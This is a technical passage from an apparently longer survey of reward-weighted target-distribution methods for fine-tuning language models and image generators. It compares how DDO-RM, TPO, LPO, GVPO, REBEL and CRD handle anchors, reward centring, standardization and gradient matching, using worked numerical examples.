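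So standardization amounts to choosing a separate tilt strength, $\kappa/\sigma$, for every prompt. This lets one setting of $\kappa$ work across reward models with different units. Kaddour tried values of $\kappa$ between 0.25 and 4 on a task in which a small transformer writes sequences of ten binary tokens. The model needed 67 updates to reach 1% error at $\kappa = 2$, 96 at the default of 1, and 260 at the weakest setting, 0.25. A wide range of values worked, though the test covered only one toy task.

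However, standardization discards the size of the reward gaps, which is informative when the scores come from a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 means that 95% of judges would prefer the better response, while a gap of 0.1 means that 52% would. With two candidates, standardization turns the rewards into +1 and −1 in both cases. Starting from even odds with $\kappa = 1$, the better response then gets a target probability of 0.88 for either gap, compared with 0.95 and 0.52 without standardization. If DDO-RM standardized its rewards in its two-candidate experiments, the reward model would contribute only the order of each pair.

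Larger groups have a related problem. Kaddour warns that if one candidate scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, the target is very sharp. In a group of 16, the first candidate's odds grow by a factor of 62, just as they would for a single correct answer. But a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.001 means judges would prefer that candidate only 50.03% of the time, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

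Group size also affects how sharp the target is. When one response in a group of $K$ is correct and the others are wrong, its standardized advantage exceeds theirs by $K/\sqrt{K-1}$. From a uniform start with $\kappa = 1$, the correct response receives 75% of the target probability in a group of 8 and 98% in a group of 64. Kaddour found that TPO's final error on an eight-token task fell from 8.9% with 4 samples per prompt to 0.36% with 64. As Kaddour acknowledges, the experiment changed both the sharpness of the target and the chance that a group contained a correct response.

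Qu and colleagues do not commit to the standard deviation. They test three rules, taken from existing policy-gradient methods, which set $1/\kappa$ to the standard deviation of the rewards, to their mean, or to 1. For pass-or-fail rewards and eight equally weighted samples, the rules produce the following total target probabilities for the correct responses:

| Correct samples | Starting total | $1/\kappa$ = standard deviation | $1/\kappa$ = mean | $1/\kappa = 1$ |
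|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.28 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The three rules differ most on hard prompts, where dividing by the mean puts nearly all the target probability on a single successful response. That is reasonable if a checker has verified the answer, but risky if the checker makes mistakes. None of the rules was consistently best across the tasks Qu and colleagues tried. The mean rule also doesn't work for learned rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary and their mean may be zero or negative.

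An older method sets the tilt strength by capping the KL divergence. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) maximize the expected reward subject to this cap and solve for the tilt strength at which the divergence reaches it. They do this because rewards and KL divergences have no natural common scale, which makes a fixed weight between them hard to choose. In the three-candidate example, a cap of 0.1 nats gives $\kappa \approx 0.36$. If the rewards were 100 times larger, $\kappa$ would be 100 times smaller and the target would be the same.

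Their cap applies to the average divergence over all the situations in a batch, and every situation shares one $\kappa$. This keeps tiny reward differences from causing large changes in probability. Suppose a batch contains the worked example and a second prompt whose rewards differ by only 0.001. With an average cap of 0.1, $\kappa$ is about 0.49, almost all the movement happens on the first prompt, and the odds on the second change by 0.05%. If the cap applied to each prompt separately, the second prompt would need an enormous $\kappa$ to reach its cap, and its probabilities would change much more despite the tiny difference in reward.

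### Moving and fixed anchors

The distribution that the target starts from, its anchor, matters little for a single update and a great deal over many. DDO-RM, TPO and LPO all anchor to the current policy, which changes after every update. If each update reached its target exactly and covered all possible responses, the policy after $t$ updates would be

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{t \kappa r(x, y)}$$

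Each update multiplies the response probabilities by another factor of $e^{\kappa r}$, so the exponents add up. In the three-candidate example with $\kappa = 0.5$, the rows for $\kappa = 1$, 2 and 5 in the earlier table also give the policy after two, four and ten exact updates. The KL penalty makes each update smaller but doesn't limit the total movement, so repeated updates concentrate the policy on the top-scored response, as in the convergence result of Qu and colleagues.

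With a fixed anchor, the target always starts from the reference policy, so it stays at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$ however many times the network trains toward it. With $\beta = 2$ and the same numbers, the policy would settle at (0.264, 0.262, 0.474). Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that this end point, by design, keeps some probability on lower-reward responses that the reference policy finds plausible. They also show that after $t$ exact updates with a moving anchor, the policy equals the fixed-anchor solution with $\beta = 1/(t\kappa)$. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a penalty for leaving the initial policy, and continuing to train gradually removes that penalty.

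DDO-RM's objective has no fixed reference. Its only KL term measures distance from the current candidate distribution, which the algorithm recomputes at each step. The number of updates and the learning rate therefore determine how far the policy drifts, and nothing in the objective counteracts that drift if the reward model gives a bad response the highest score.

One could combine the two penalties. If the objective charges $1/\kappa$ per nat for leaving the current policy and $\beta$ per nat for leaving the reference, the same derivation gives

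$$q \propto p^{\,1-a}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,a}\; e^{(1-a)\kappa r}, \qquad a = \frac{\kappa\beta}{1+\kappa\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for the reference policy's probabilities over the same candidates. Repeated updates then approach the fixed-anchor solution in limited steps.

When a fixed anchor is used with fresh samples, the samples come from the current policy rather than the reference. Shu and colleagues show that each candidate's weight then needs an extra factor, the ratio of its probability under the reference policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Without that ratio, the target is anchored to the sampling policy, even if the objective is written with a fixed reference. However, the ratio can make the weights extreme once the policy has moved far from the reference, for the same reason that old samples cause trouble in LPO.

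Shu and colleagues avoid the ratio by drawing all the samples from the reference policy before training. Their method, BOLT, gives each response the weight $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, with $Z$ estimated from the samples, and then trains on the weighted responses as ordinary supervised data. They compared it with using the raw reward as the weight, which ignores wrong answers when correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with BOLT reached 90.7% on GSM8K, against 89.2% with raw weights, and 62.0% against 58.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These are single runs, and BOLT also gives every prompt the same total weight, whereas raw rewards give more weight to prompts with more correct samples. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping some probability on wrong answers.

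The main argument for a moving anchor is that it provides fresh samples. Shu and colleagues prove that refreshing the anchor and sampling again is more likely to produce a high-reward response than drawing the same total number of samples from the initial policy. For example, suppose 1% of the initial policy's responses are good and each exact update multiplies the odds of a good response by $e$. Four rounds of eight samples, with an update between rounds, then have about a 90% chance of finding at least one good response, compared with 28% for 32 samples from the initial policy.

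That comparison makes the moving anchor look better than it would in practice, because an exact update raises the probability of good responses even if none has been sampled. In this example, the first eight samples contain no good response 92% of the time, in which case a real update would have no good response to reinforce. The proof allows some deviation from the exact path, but the advantage shrinks as the deviation grows.

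A third possibility is to drop the anchor. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, train image generators and robot controllers toward a target that depends only on standardized rewards:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\kappa u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\kappa u_j}}$$

This is equivalent to anchoring to a uniform distribution over the candidates, so the target for a given group stays the same as the policy changes. The aim is to stop training from collapsing onto one solution. If two equally successful robot trajectories have candidate probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a target anchored to those probabilities preserves the imbalance, while this one gives the trajectories equal shares. This applies only to individual trajectories, so if nine out of ten equally successful trajectories follow the same route, that route still receives 90% of the target.

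The anchor's effect is easy to see with long text responses. In the earlier pair of 100-token responses, the better one trails by 20 nats and has a standardized reward 2 points higher. An anchored target with summed scores requires a change of 2 nats. Without the anchor, the better response must go from trailing by 20 nats to leading by 2, a change of 22. This makes the learning signal much stronger, but it also puts much more pressure on the policy to make large changes. Kaddour found that removing the anchor from TPO made it consistently worse on short sequences. LPO's uniform start doesn't have this problem because it represents the current policy.

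Ma and colleagues also skip any group in which the highest and lowest rewards differ by less than a set threshold. A threshold larger than the noise in the rewards would protect TPO from the problem in Kaddour's 0.001 example, but it would have to be set in reward units, and standardization was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Earlier uses of exponential reweighting

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) analysed a procedure Hinton had proposed in 1989, which multiplies each action's probability by its average payoff and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They gave conditions that guarantee this raises the average payoff, even when the parameters change by a large amount. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between reweighting the data and fitting a model to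 it.

Multiplying by the reward itself requires positive rewards and a meaningful zero. For the three candidates, it gives (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) and an expected reward of 2.58. Adding 10 to every reward changes the distribution to (0.462, 0.303, 0.235) and lowers the expected reward, measured on the original scale, to 2.01. Multiplying by an exponential of the reward gives the same distribution when a constant is added to every reward, so it suits learned reward models better.

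Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) use the exponential form in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They were concerned that a policy that jumps to the best action seen so far stops exploring and settles too early on a poor solution, so their method maximizes expected return while limiting the KL divergence between the new policy's behaviour and the observed data. The solution multiplies the old probabilities by an exponential, as in the formula for $q$, but the exponent includes a learned estimate of an action's longer-term consequences as well as its immediate reward. When the action is a complete response, no later state follows, so the exponent needs only the reward.

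Their experiments also show that the result can depend heavily on the starting policy. In simulated robot table tennis, a policy that initially succeeded about 24% of the time sometimes converged prematurely at about 39%, despite the cap on each step, whereas a better initial policy could reach about 59%.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues combined the exponential target with neural networks. Their method first builds a target by reweighting sampled actions according to a learned estimate of future reward, then fits a policy to it by training a network on the reweighted actions with supervised learning. The second stage has its own KL limit to keep the network from overfitting the sampled actions. The language-model versions don't need the learned estimate because they can score complete responses directly.

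Zhang and colleagues attribute the formula to mirror descent, a family of optimization methods that can measure the size of a step by KL divergence, and to the closely related exponentiated-gradient algorithms. The parts they present as new are formulating language-model training as a decision over a finite candidate set, using a learned reward model to build the target, and distilling that target into the model. They do not discuss the methods of Peters and colleagues or Abdolmaleki and colleagues, which makes it less clear how much is new. Shu and colleagues describe an earlier language-model method, VAR, that weights responses in a fixed dataset by the exponential of a learned reward. DDO-RM differs from VAR in normalizing over the candidates for a single prompt, so a response can gain probability only if others in its set lose some.

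## What centring the rewards changes

Before DDO-RM builds its target, it subtracts an average from every reward. The average weights each candidate's reward by that candidate's current probability:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad \text{with} \quad \bar r = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + \dots + p_K r_K$$

If the policy chose among the $K$ candidates with the probabilities in $p$, its average reward would be $\bar r$. The centred reward $\tilde r_i$ measures how far candidate $i$'s reward is above or below that average. In the three-candidate example, with $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and rewards 1, 2 and 4, the average is 1.9 and the centred rewards are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1.

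### Why the target stays the same

Subtracting any constant $c$ from all the rewards multiplies the top and the bottom of the target formula by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_i\, e^{\kappa (r_i - c)}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\kappa (r_j - c)}} = \frac{e^{-\kappa c}\, p_i\, e^{\kappa r_i}}{e^{-\kappa c} \sum_j p_j\, e^{\kappa r_j}} = q_i$$

The constant may depend on the prompt, the policy and the rewards, as long as it is the same for every candidate. The policy-weighted average meets that condition, so centring does not change $q$.

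With $\kappa = 0.5$, the products $p_i e^{\kappa \tilde r_i}$ are 0.319, 0.315 and 0.572, compared with 0.824, 0.815 and 1.478 for the uncentred rewards. Centring divides each product by $e^{0.95}$, or about 2.59, so rescaling them to sum to one gives the same target distribution as before, (0.264, 0.262, 0.474).

Zhang and colleagues make this point in their proof of the target formula. Later in the DDO-RM paper, however, they say that centring and the KL penalty both make the method less sensitive to badly calibrated reward scores. Centring cannot do this for the target. If the reward model scores all the candidates too high by the same amount, the error does not change the target, with or without centring. If it scores only C too high, by 1, the gap between C and A grows from 3 to 4, and centring leaves it at 4. Any protection DDO-RM has against such errors comes from the KL penalty.

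Qu and colleagues note that softmax also cancels any other baseline with a single value per prompt, such as the group mean that GRPO and its relatives subtract, or the reward of the policy's most likely response. But dividing the rewards by their standard deviation does change the target.

### What the sign of a centred reward means

Centred rewards are still useful for seeing where the probability goes. Since they average zero under $p$, the sum $\sum_j p_j e^{\kappa \tilde r_j}$ is close to 1 when $\kappa$ is small. The numerator is close to $p_i(1 + \kappa \tilde r_i)$, so

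$$q_i - p_i \approx \kappa\, p_i\, \tilde r_i$$

with an error that shrinks like $\kappa^2$. To this approximation, candidates with positive centred rewards gain probability and those with negative ones lose it. The approximation is good at $\kappa = 0.1$ and poor at $\kappa = 0.5$:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate probability $p_i$ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Approximate target, $\kappa = 0.1$ | 0.455 | 0.303 | 0.242 |
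| Exact target, $\kappa = 0.1$ | 0.454 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Approximate target, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.410 |
| Exact target, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 |

The sign rule holds at every $\kappa$ for candidates with negative centred rewards, so they always lose probability. A candidate gains probability only if $e^{\kappa \tilde r_i}$ exceeds the average of that quantity under $p$. This average is at least 1 because the exponential is convex, and a negative centred reward makes $e^{\kappa \tilde r_i}$ less than 1. A candidate with a positive centred reward may gain or lose probability. For example, B, whose centred reward is 0.1, loses probability once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.15.

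The rule works only with the policy-weighted average. The plain mean of the three rewards is 2.33, which puts B 0.33 below average, but B gains probability at $\kappa = 0.1$. Policy-weighted centring is also necessary for the approximate probabilities to sum to one.

For two candidates whose rewards differ by $d$, the probability of the better one rises by about $\kappa\, p(1-p)\, d$, where $p is its current probability. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, the gain is 0.025 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.001 when $p = 0.99$. Summed scores push $p$ to nearly 0 or 1, where $p(1-p)$ is small, so they leave little for training to correct.

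The policy-weighted average also appears automatically when differentiating a softmax, because raising one candidate's score lowers the probability of all the others. *Rank-Induced PL Mirror Descent* (Zhang, 2025), which shares its first author with DDO-RM, derives this for a different problem, repeatedly choosing among experts who are not always available. In DDO-RM's notation, the derivative of the average reward with respect to candidate $i$'s score is $p_i \tilde r_i / \tau$. Since $\kappa = \eta/\tau$, the small-$\kappa$ change in each probability is $\eta$ times that derivative. Following the gradient of the average reward therefore gives the same direction even if the rewards are not centred first.

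### Overflow and clipping

Centring can keep exponentials within the range a computer can store. A 32-bit floating-point number overflows at about $e^{89}$, so rewards of 101, 102 and 104 with $\kappa = 1$ would overflow if exponentiated directly, while their centred values are again −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. But centring doesn't always prevent overflow. If a response with probability 0.001 scores 100 and the only other response scores 0, the policy-weighted average is 0.1 and the first response's centred reward is still 99.9. Standard softmax routines avoid overflow by subtracting the largest score instead, so that no exponent exceeds 0.

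Centring does alter the target if a developer clips or otherwise transforms the rewards afterwards. Suppose the code clips rewards to [−1, 1] and $\kappa = 0.5$. Clipping the raw rewards turns 1, 2 and 4 into 1, 1 and 1, so the target equals $p$ and training does not change the policy. Clipping after policy-weighted centring gives rewards of −0.9, 0.1 and 1, and a target of (0.331, 0.327, 0.342). Subtracting the plain mean before clipping gives a target of (0.342, 0.286, 0.372). DDO-RM's published algorithm has no clipping step, so removing the centring from it would have no effect.

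### Where a loss depends on centring

Some methods skip the target distribution and fit the policy's log-probabilities to the rewards by squared error. They start from the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which becomes, after taking logarithms,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The policy's implicit reward is $R_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. To match the target distribution, the network must be trained until $R_\theta(x,y)$ equals $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$, not $r(x,y)$ alone, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is intractable to compute.

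Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GVPO++* that leaving that term out produces the wrong policy. Suppose A, B and C are the only possible responses, the reference probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $\beta = 2$. A perfect match between $R_\theta$ and $r$ would require probabilities of 0.824, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to 3.118 rather than 1. If the three squared errors are weighted equally, the closest valid policy is (0.302, 0.301, 0.397), whereas the optimal policy is (0.264, 0.262, 0.474). Adding 10 to every reward moves the closest policy to (0.324, 0.324, 0.352), which is almost uniform, although the preferences are unchanged.

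The remedy uses the fact that $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Take $K$ responses and any weights $w_j$ that sum to one, and subtract the weighted average from both sides:

$$r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j = R^*_i - \sum_j w_j R^*_j$$

where $R^*$ is the implicit reward of $\pi^*$. The normalizer has gone, and training can minimize the squared difference between the two sides, with $R_\theta$ in place of $R^*$. In the example, the loss now reaches zero at (0.264, 0.262, 0.474), and adding 10 to every reward makes no difference.

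Both sides need the subtraction. With centred rewards and uncentred implicit rewards, the required probabilities in the example would still sum to 1.206.

### REBEL: differences between two responses

The simplest way to remove the normalizer is to subtract one response's equation from another's. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, sample two responses $y$ and $y'$ to each prompt and minimize

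$$\left( \frac{1}{\kappa}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} \right] - \big[ r(x,y) - r(x,y') \big] \right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the update, so the anchor moves. (They write $\eta$ for $\kappa$.) For C and A in the running example, the reward gap is 3. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the loss asks the log-odds of C against A to rise by 1.5, which takes the odds from 0.4 to 1.79. The target distribution has the same odds, 0.474 to 0.264. If the regression fitted every pair exactly, REBEL would reproduce the exponential update over all possible responses.

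No network fits every pair exactly, so Gao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that requires only a small average squared error $\varepsilon$ on the kind of pairs used in training. After $T$ updates, the best policy so far falls short of any comparison policy by at most order $\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the probability under the comparison policy to the probability under the distribution that supplied $y'$. If good responses are a thousand times rarer in the samples than under the comparison policy, $C$ is at least 1,000, and the regression has to be very accurate to keep the bound small.

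REBEL was tested on summarizing Reddit posts, with a learned reward model and with GPT-4 comparing the results to human-written summaries. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters won 55.1% of comparisons after REBEL, 51.7% after PPO and 47.2% after iterative DPO. The iterative DPO result is the most informative because that baseline was the same program with a DPO loss, which used only which response scored higher. The size of the reward gap therefore seems to be useful information, although REBEL's policy also moved somewhat further from its starting point. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1% and PPO 77.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between REBEL's runs.

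A second comparison with DPO was closer. Gao and colleagues generated five responses per prompt with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, kept the best and the worst, and used the same pairs for both methods. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended requests, the win rate was 41.8% for one round of REBEL and 41.6% for DPO. Corrected for response length, the rates were 48.3% and 44.9%.

Kim and colleagues prove that learning from reward differences can converge faster than DPO because it avoids the randomness in preference labels. This is a theoretical reason to expect some advantage, but the proof assumes noiseless rewards. A learned reward model's scores are deterministic but may still be wrong.

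### GVPO: centring over a group

Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO) extends the idea from two responses to $K$. Zhang, Hong and colleagues noticed that many training methods update the network by a weighted sum of the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, and that $\log Z(x)$ drops out whenever the weights for a prompt sum to zero. GVPO's weights, up to a common factor, are

$$(r_i - \bar r) - (R_{\theta,i} - \bar R_\theta)$$

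where both averages are plain means over the group. When training starts from the reference policy, all the implicit rewards are zero, and responses with above-average rewards become more likely. The push on each response weakens as its implicit reward catches up, and it reverses if the policy overshoots.

These weights are the gradient of a squared-error loss. If $e_i = r_i - R_{\theta,i}$ is the error on response $i$, the loss is proportional to the variance of the errors across the group, hence the method's name. The variance is also a sum over pairs:

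$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (e_i - \bar e)^2 = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i<j} (e_i - e_j)^2$$

Each term on the right is a REBEL loss for one pair, so sampling eight responses gives 28 comparisons.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ is the only policy that minimizes the loss over the full distribution of responses. At zero loss, $r - R_\theta$ is the same for every response, so $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$ times a constant. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the constant is 1. The samples may come from any distribution that gives some probability to every response the reference policy could produce, and the loss doesn't use the sampler's probabilities. This makes old responses, or responses from an unknown source, easier to use in GVPO than in LPO. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing some of the eight fresh samples with stored ones had little effect on accuracy.

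The theorem applies to a loss over all possible responses. With a group of five samples, zero loss fixes only the ratios between their probabilities, so their total probability can still drift, as it can with a target distribution.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested what the centred implicit rewards contribute by removing them from the weights, leaving only $r_i - \bar r$, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The run diverged about a tenth of the way through, and the model averaged 38.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for full GVPO and 35.0 before training. In another test, they expanded the square into separate terms and deleted one term that involves the implicit rewards while keeping another. The model then produced gibberish and scored zero on every benchmark.

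In the same setting, GRPO averaged 46.7 and GSPO, the best of the other baselines, averaged 49.3. The 5.3-point advantage over GRPO comes from only one run per method. When Zhang, Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was about 1.2 points.

They also tried a learned reward model, the case closest to DDO-RM's. Starting from the same summarization model, with samples scored by the same reward model, GVPO reached an average reward of 5.75 and DPO reached 4.83. Three human raters compared 100 pairs of summaries and preferred GVPO's in 66% of cases. Their judgement is better evidence than the reward scores, because the reward model also supplied the training signal.

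*GVPO++* also applies the method without a reward model. If the reward is the log-ratio of a teacher model's probability to the reference policy's, the reference cancels and the loss becomes the variance of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}})$ across the group. This loss uses only the probabilities of whole responses, so the teacher and student can use different tokenizers. A 1.5-billion-parameter student trained this way with an 8-billion-parameter teacher averaged 36.0 on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8 with a policy gradient. Some of the gain probably came from an added correction for response length, because GVPO generally did worse when the correction was weak or absent.

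### Centred Reward Distillation: a reward-weighted mean

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same cancellation to image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, and the probability of a finished image takes too much computation to calculate. They instead estimate the implicit reward by adding noise to a generated image, having both the trained model and the reference model predict how to undo it, and taking the difference between their squared errors. If the trained model predicts better, the image has presumably become more likely.

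Their method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), first standardizes the rewards within each group of images. It then centres rewards and implicit rewards with weights that favour high-scoring images:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ only controls how uneven the weights are, and is unrelated to DDO-RM's temperature. When $\tau$ is very large, the subtracted value is the plain mean, which recovers GVPO. When $\tau$ is near zero, it is the highest reward in the group, and with two images this gives REBEL's loss, up to a factor of one half.

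Zhu and colleagues also describe a variant that applies a softmax over the group to the rewards and to the implicit rewards, then minimizes the cross-entropy between the two resulting distributions. The softmax cancels the normalizer by division, so there is no need for explicit centring, which cancels it by subtraction. If the reference is the policy that generated the samples, the two distributions are the ones LPO compares immediately after sampling. Squared-error fitting and target distributions are therefore two ways of using the same equation.

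Zhu and colleagues used CRD to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 images per prompt. The model's score on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for image generators, reached 0.95. On a test of legible text, CRD raised accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. DiffusionNFT and AWM both reached 0.97, but their images became much worse by other measures. ImageReward, a learned estimate of human preference, was 0.87 for both the original model and CRD, but fell to −0.81 for DiffusionNFT and −0.64 for AWM. With guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, AWM beat CRD by scoring 0.96 on both text accuracy and ImageReward, though Zhu and colleagues describe those images as over-saturated.

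CRD probably preserved image quality because it penalizes distance from the original model and updates its moving reference slowly, not because it centres the rewards. When Zhu and colleagues kept the centring but updated the reference quickly, the generator collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. Adding their distance penalty to DiffusionNFT improved its images too.

### Which average to subtract

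For an exponential target, the three averages are interchangeable unless something transforms the rewards afterwards. In a squared-error loss, they agree on the ideal solution and differ on the way there. Whatever weights define the average, the loss equals

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big(e_i - \sum_j w_j e_j\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (e_i - \bar e)^2 + \Big(\bar e - \sum_j w_j e_j\Big)^2$$

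where $\bar e$ is the plain mean of the errors. The first term is GVPO's variance. The second is an extra penalty when the weighted average of the errors differs from the plain one. Both terms vanish when all the errors are equal, so a network that can fit the rewards perfectly ends at the same policy with any weights. If it cannot, the weights influence which errors remain, and reward-based weights give priority to the comparisons between the best responses and the rest.

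The weights also change the first update. For the three candidates, starting from the reference policy, the averages compare as follows:

| Average subtracted | Value | Centred rewards of A, B, C | Initial push on A, B, C in a squared-error loss | Target at $\kappa = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.33 | −1.33, −0.33, 1.67 | −1.33, −0.33, 1.67 | 0.264, 0.262, 0.474 |
| Policy-weighted | 1.90 | −0.90, 0.10, 2.10 | −1.55, −0.29, 1.84 | 0.264, 0.262, 0.474 |
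| Reward-weighted, $\tau = 1$ | 3.65 | −2.65, −1.65, 0.35 | −2.48, −1.20, 3.68 | 0.264, 0.262, 0.474 |

The push on each response is proportional to how strongly the loss raises or lowers its implicit reward. Compared with the plain mean, reward-based weights make the push about twice as strong on A and C and more than three times as strong on B. A higher learning rate could reproduce the overall increase but not the change in proportions. With only two responses, the pushes are always equal and opposite, so the weights affect only how much each pair counts.

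In practice, the choice of $\tau$ seems to make little difference. Zhu and colleagues tried $\tau$ at 1, 10, 100 and infinity, found nearly identical learning curves, and used the plain mean in all their other experiments. But they standardized their rewards, so even $\tau = 10$ is close to a plain mean. They did not report results for $\tau$ below 1, where the weights would concentrate on the best image and the choice would matter most.

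## How the network is trained to match the target

Once the target $q$ is in place, training changes the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between $q$ and the candidate distribution $p$:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log p_i$$

Training treats $q$ as constant, so only $p$ depends on the weights. In the three-candidate example, with $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $q = (0.264, 0.262, 0.474)$, the loss starts at 1.261 and cannot fall below 1.056, the entropy of $q$. The difference, 0.205, is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$.

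### The gradient on the candidate scores

Since $p$ is a softmax of the scores, $\log p_i = s_i - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$. The target probabilities sum to one, so the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{i} q_i s_i + \log \sum_{j} e^{s_j}$$

The derivative of the left-hand term with respect to $s_i$ is $-q_i$, and the derivative of the logarithm is $p_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i - q_i$$

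DDO-RM divides each average log-probability by $\tau$ before the softmax, so the derivative with respect to that average is $(p_i - q_i)/\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ therefore also increases the gradient.

In the example, $p - q = (0.236, 0.038, -0.274)$. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction, so C's score rises, A's falls and B's falls slightly. B's probability can still rise for a while because A's score falls much further. If the three scores were free parameters and the step size were 1, B's probability would rise from 0.300 to 0.305 after one step.

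The scores are not free numbers in a real network. The chain rule carries the gradient back to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - q_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This holds for summed scores and for whole-response log-ratios, since the sampling policy's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$.

The coefficients $p_i - q_i$ sum to zero because $p$ and $q$ both sum to one. If all the candidates open with the same sentence, its log-probability is part of every summed score, so its gradient appears $K$ times with coefficients that cancel. Training then changes only what comes after the responses diverge. Qu and colleagues describe the zero sum as a built-in control variate, a standard device for removing noise from an estimate. The cancellation is incomplete in DDO-RM because it averages log-probabilities over each response's length. If a 100-token response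 and a 200-token response share an opening, dividing by length leaves a net push on the opening's probability, upward if the shorter response is better and downward if it is worse.

Each coefficient also lies between −1 and 1, and the coefficients' absolute values add up to at most 2. These bounds hold however large the rewards are, although multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 can change the target completely. They do not limit the size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, which sums contributions from every token and can be large for a long response.

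The gradient with respect to the scores is zero when $p = q$. Kaddour proves that, for a fixed $q$, no other distribution over the candidates makes it zero, so training has a definite stopping point.

### Frozen and recomputed targets

That stopping place exists only if the target stays still. TPO and LPO compute $q$ once, when they sample the responses, and keep it for every gradient step on that batch. DDO-RM's algorithm computes new scores, a new $p$ and a new $q$ at each update. The table compares the two procedures in the three-candidate example, again treating the scores as free numbers and using a step size of 1:

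| Steps taken | C's probability, frozen target | C's probability, recomputed target | C's recomputed target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.488 | 0.765 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.674 | 0.874 |
| 10 | 0.471 | 0.861 | 0.954 |

C's probability levels off at 0.474 if the target is frozen, but if the target is recomputed, it passes that value by the third step and keeps rising, because each new target starts from the latest policy. The gradient shrinks as C approaches certainty but never reaches zero. When $\kappa$ is small, repeatedly recomputing the target amounts to following the gradient of the average reward over the candidates, so each target mainly sets the direction of the update.

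Freezing the target also affects prompts whose candidates all earn the same reward. These prompts contribute nothing to the first step, but steps taken for other prompts change the policy's answers to them too. If one of eight equally likely candidates drifts from its target of 0.125 to 0.20, its coefficient becomes 0.075 and the next pass pushes its probability back down. Kaddour points out that this pull toward the earlier policy limits drift when training makes several passes over a batch. A recomputed target would move to 0.20 with the policy, so it would not correct the drift.

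How much freezing matters depends on how often training returns to the same prompt. Kaddour usually trained small transformers for four passes over each batch, and training remained stable with as many as 16. In the main LPO runs, by contrast, each prompt's target seems to guide only one step. Qu and colleagues sampled responses for 256 mathematics prompts at a time, split the prompts into two groups of 128, and made one update on each group. The policy has moved slightly by the second update. But with one update per group at a learning rate of one millionth, it is unlikely to come near its target before new samples replace that target.

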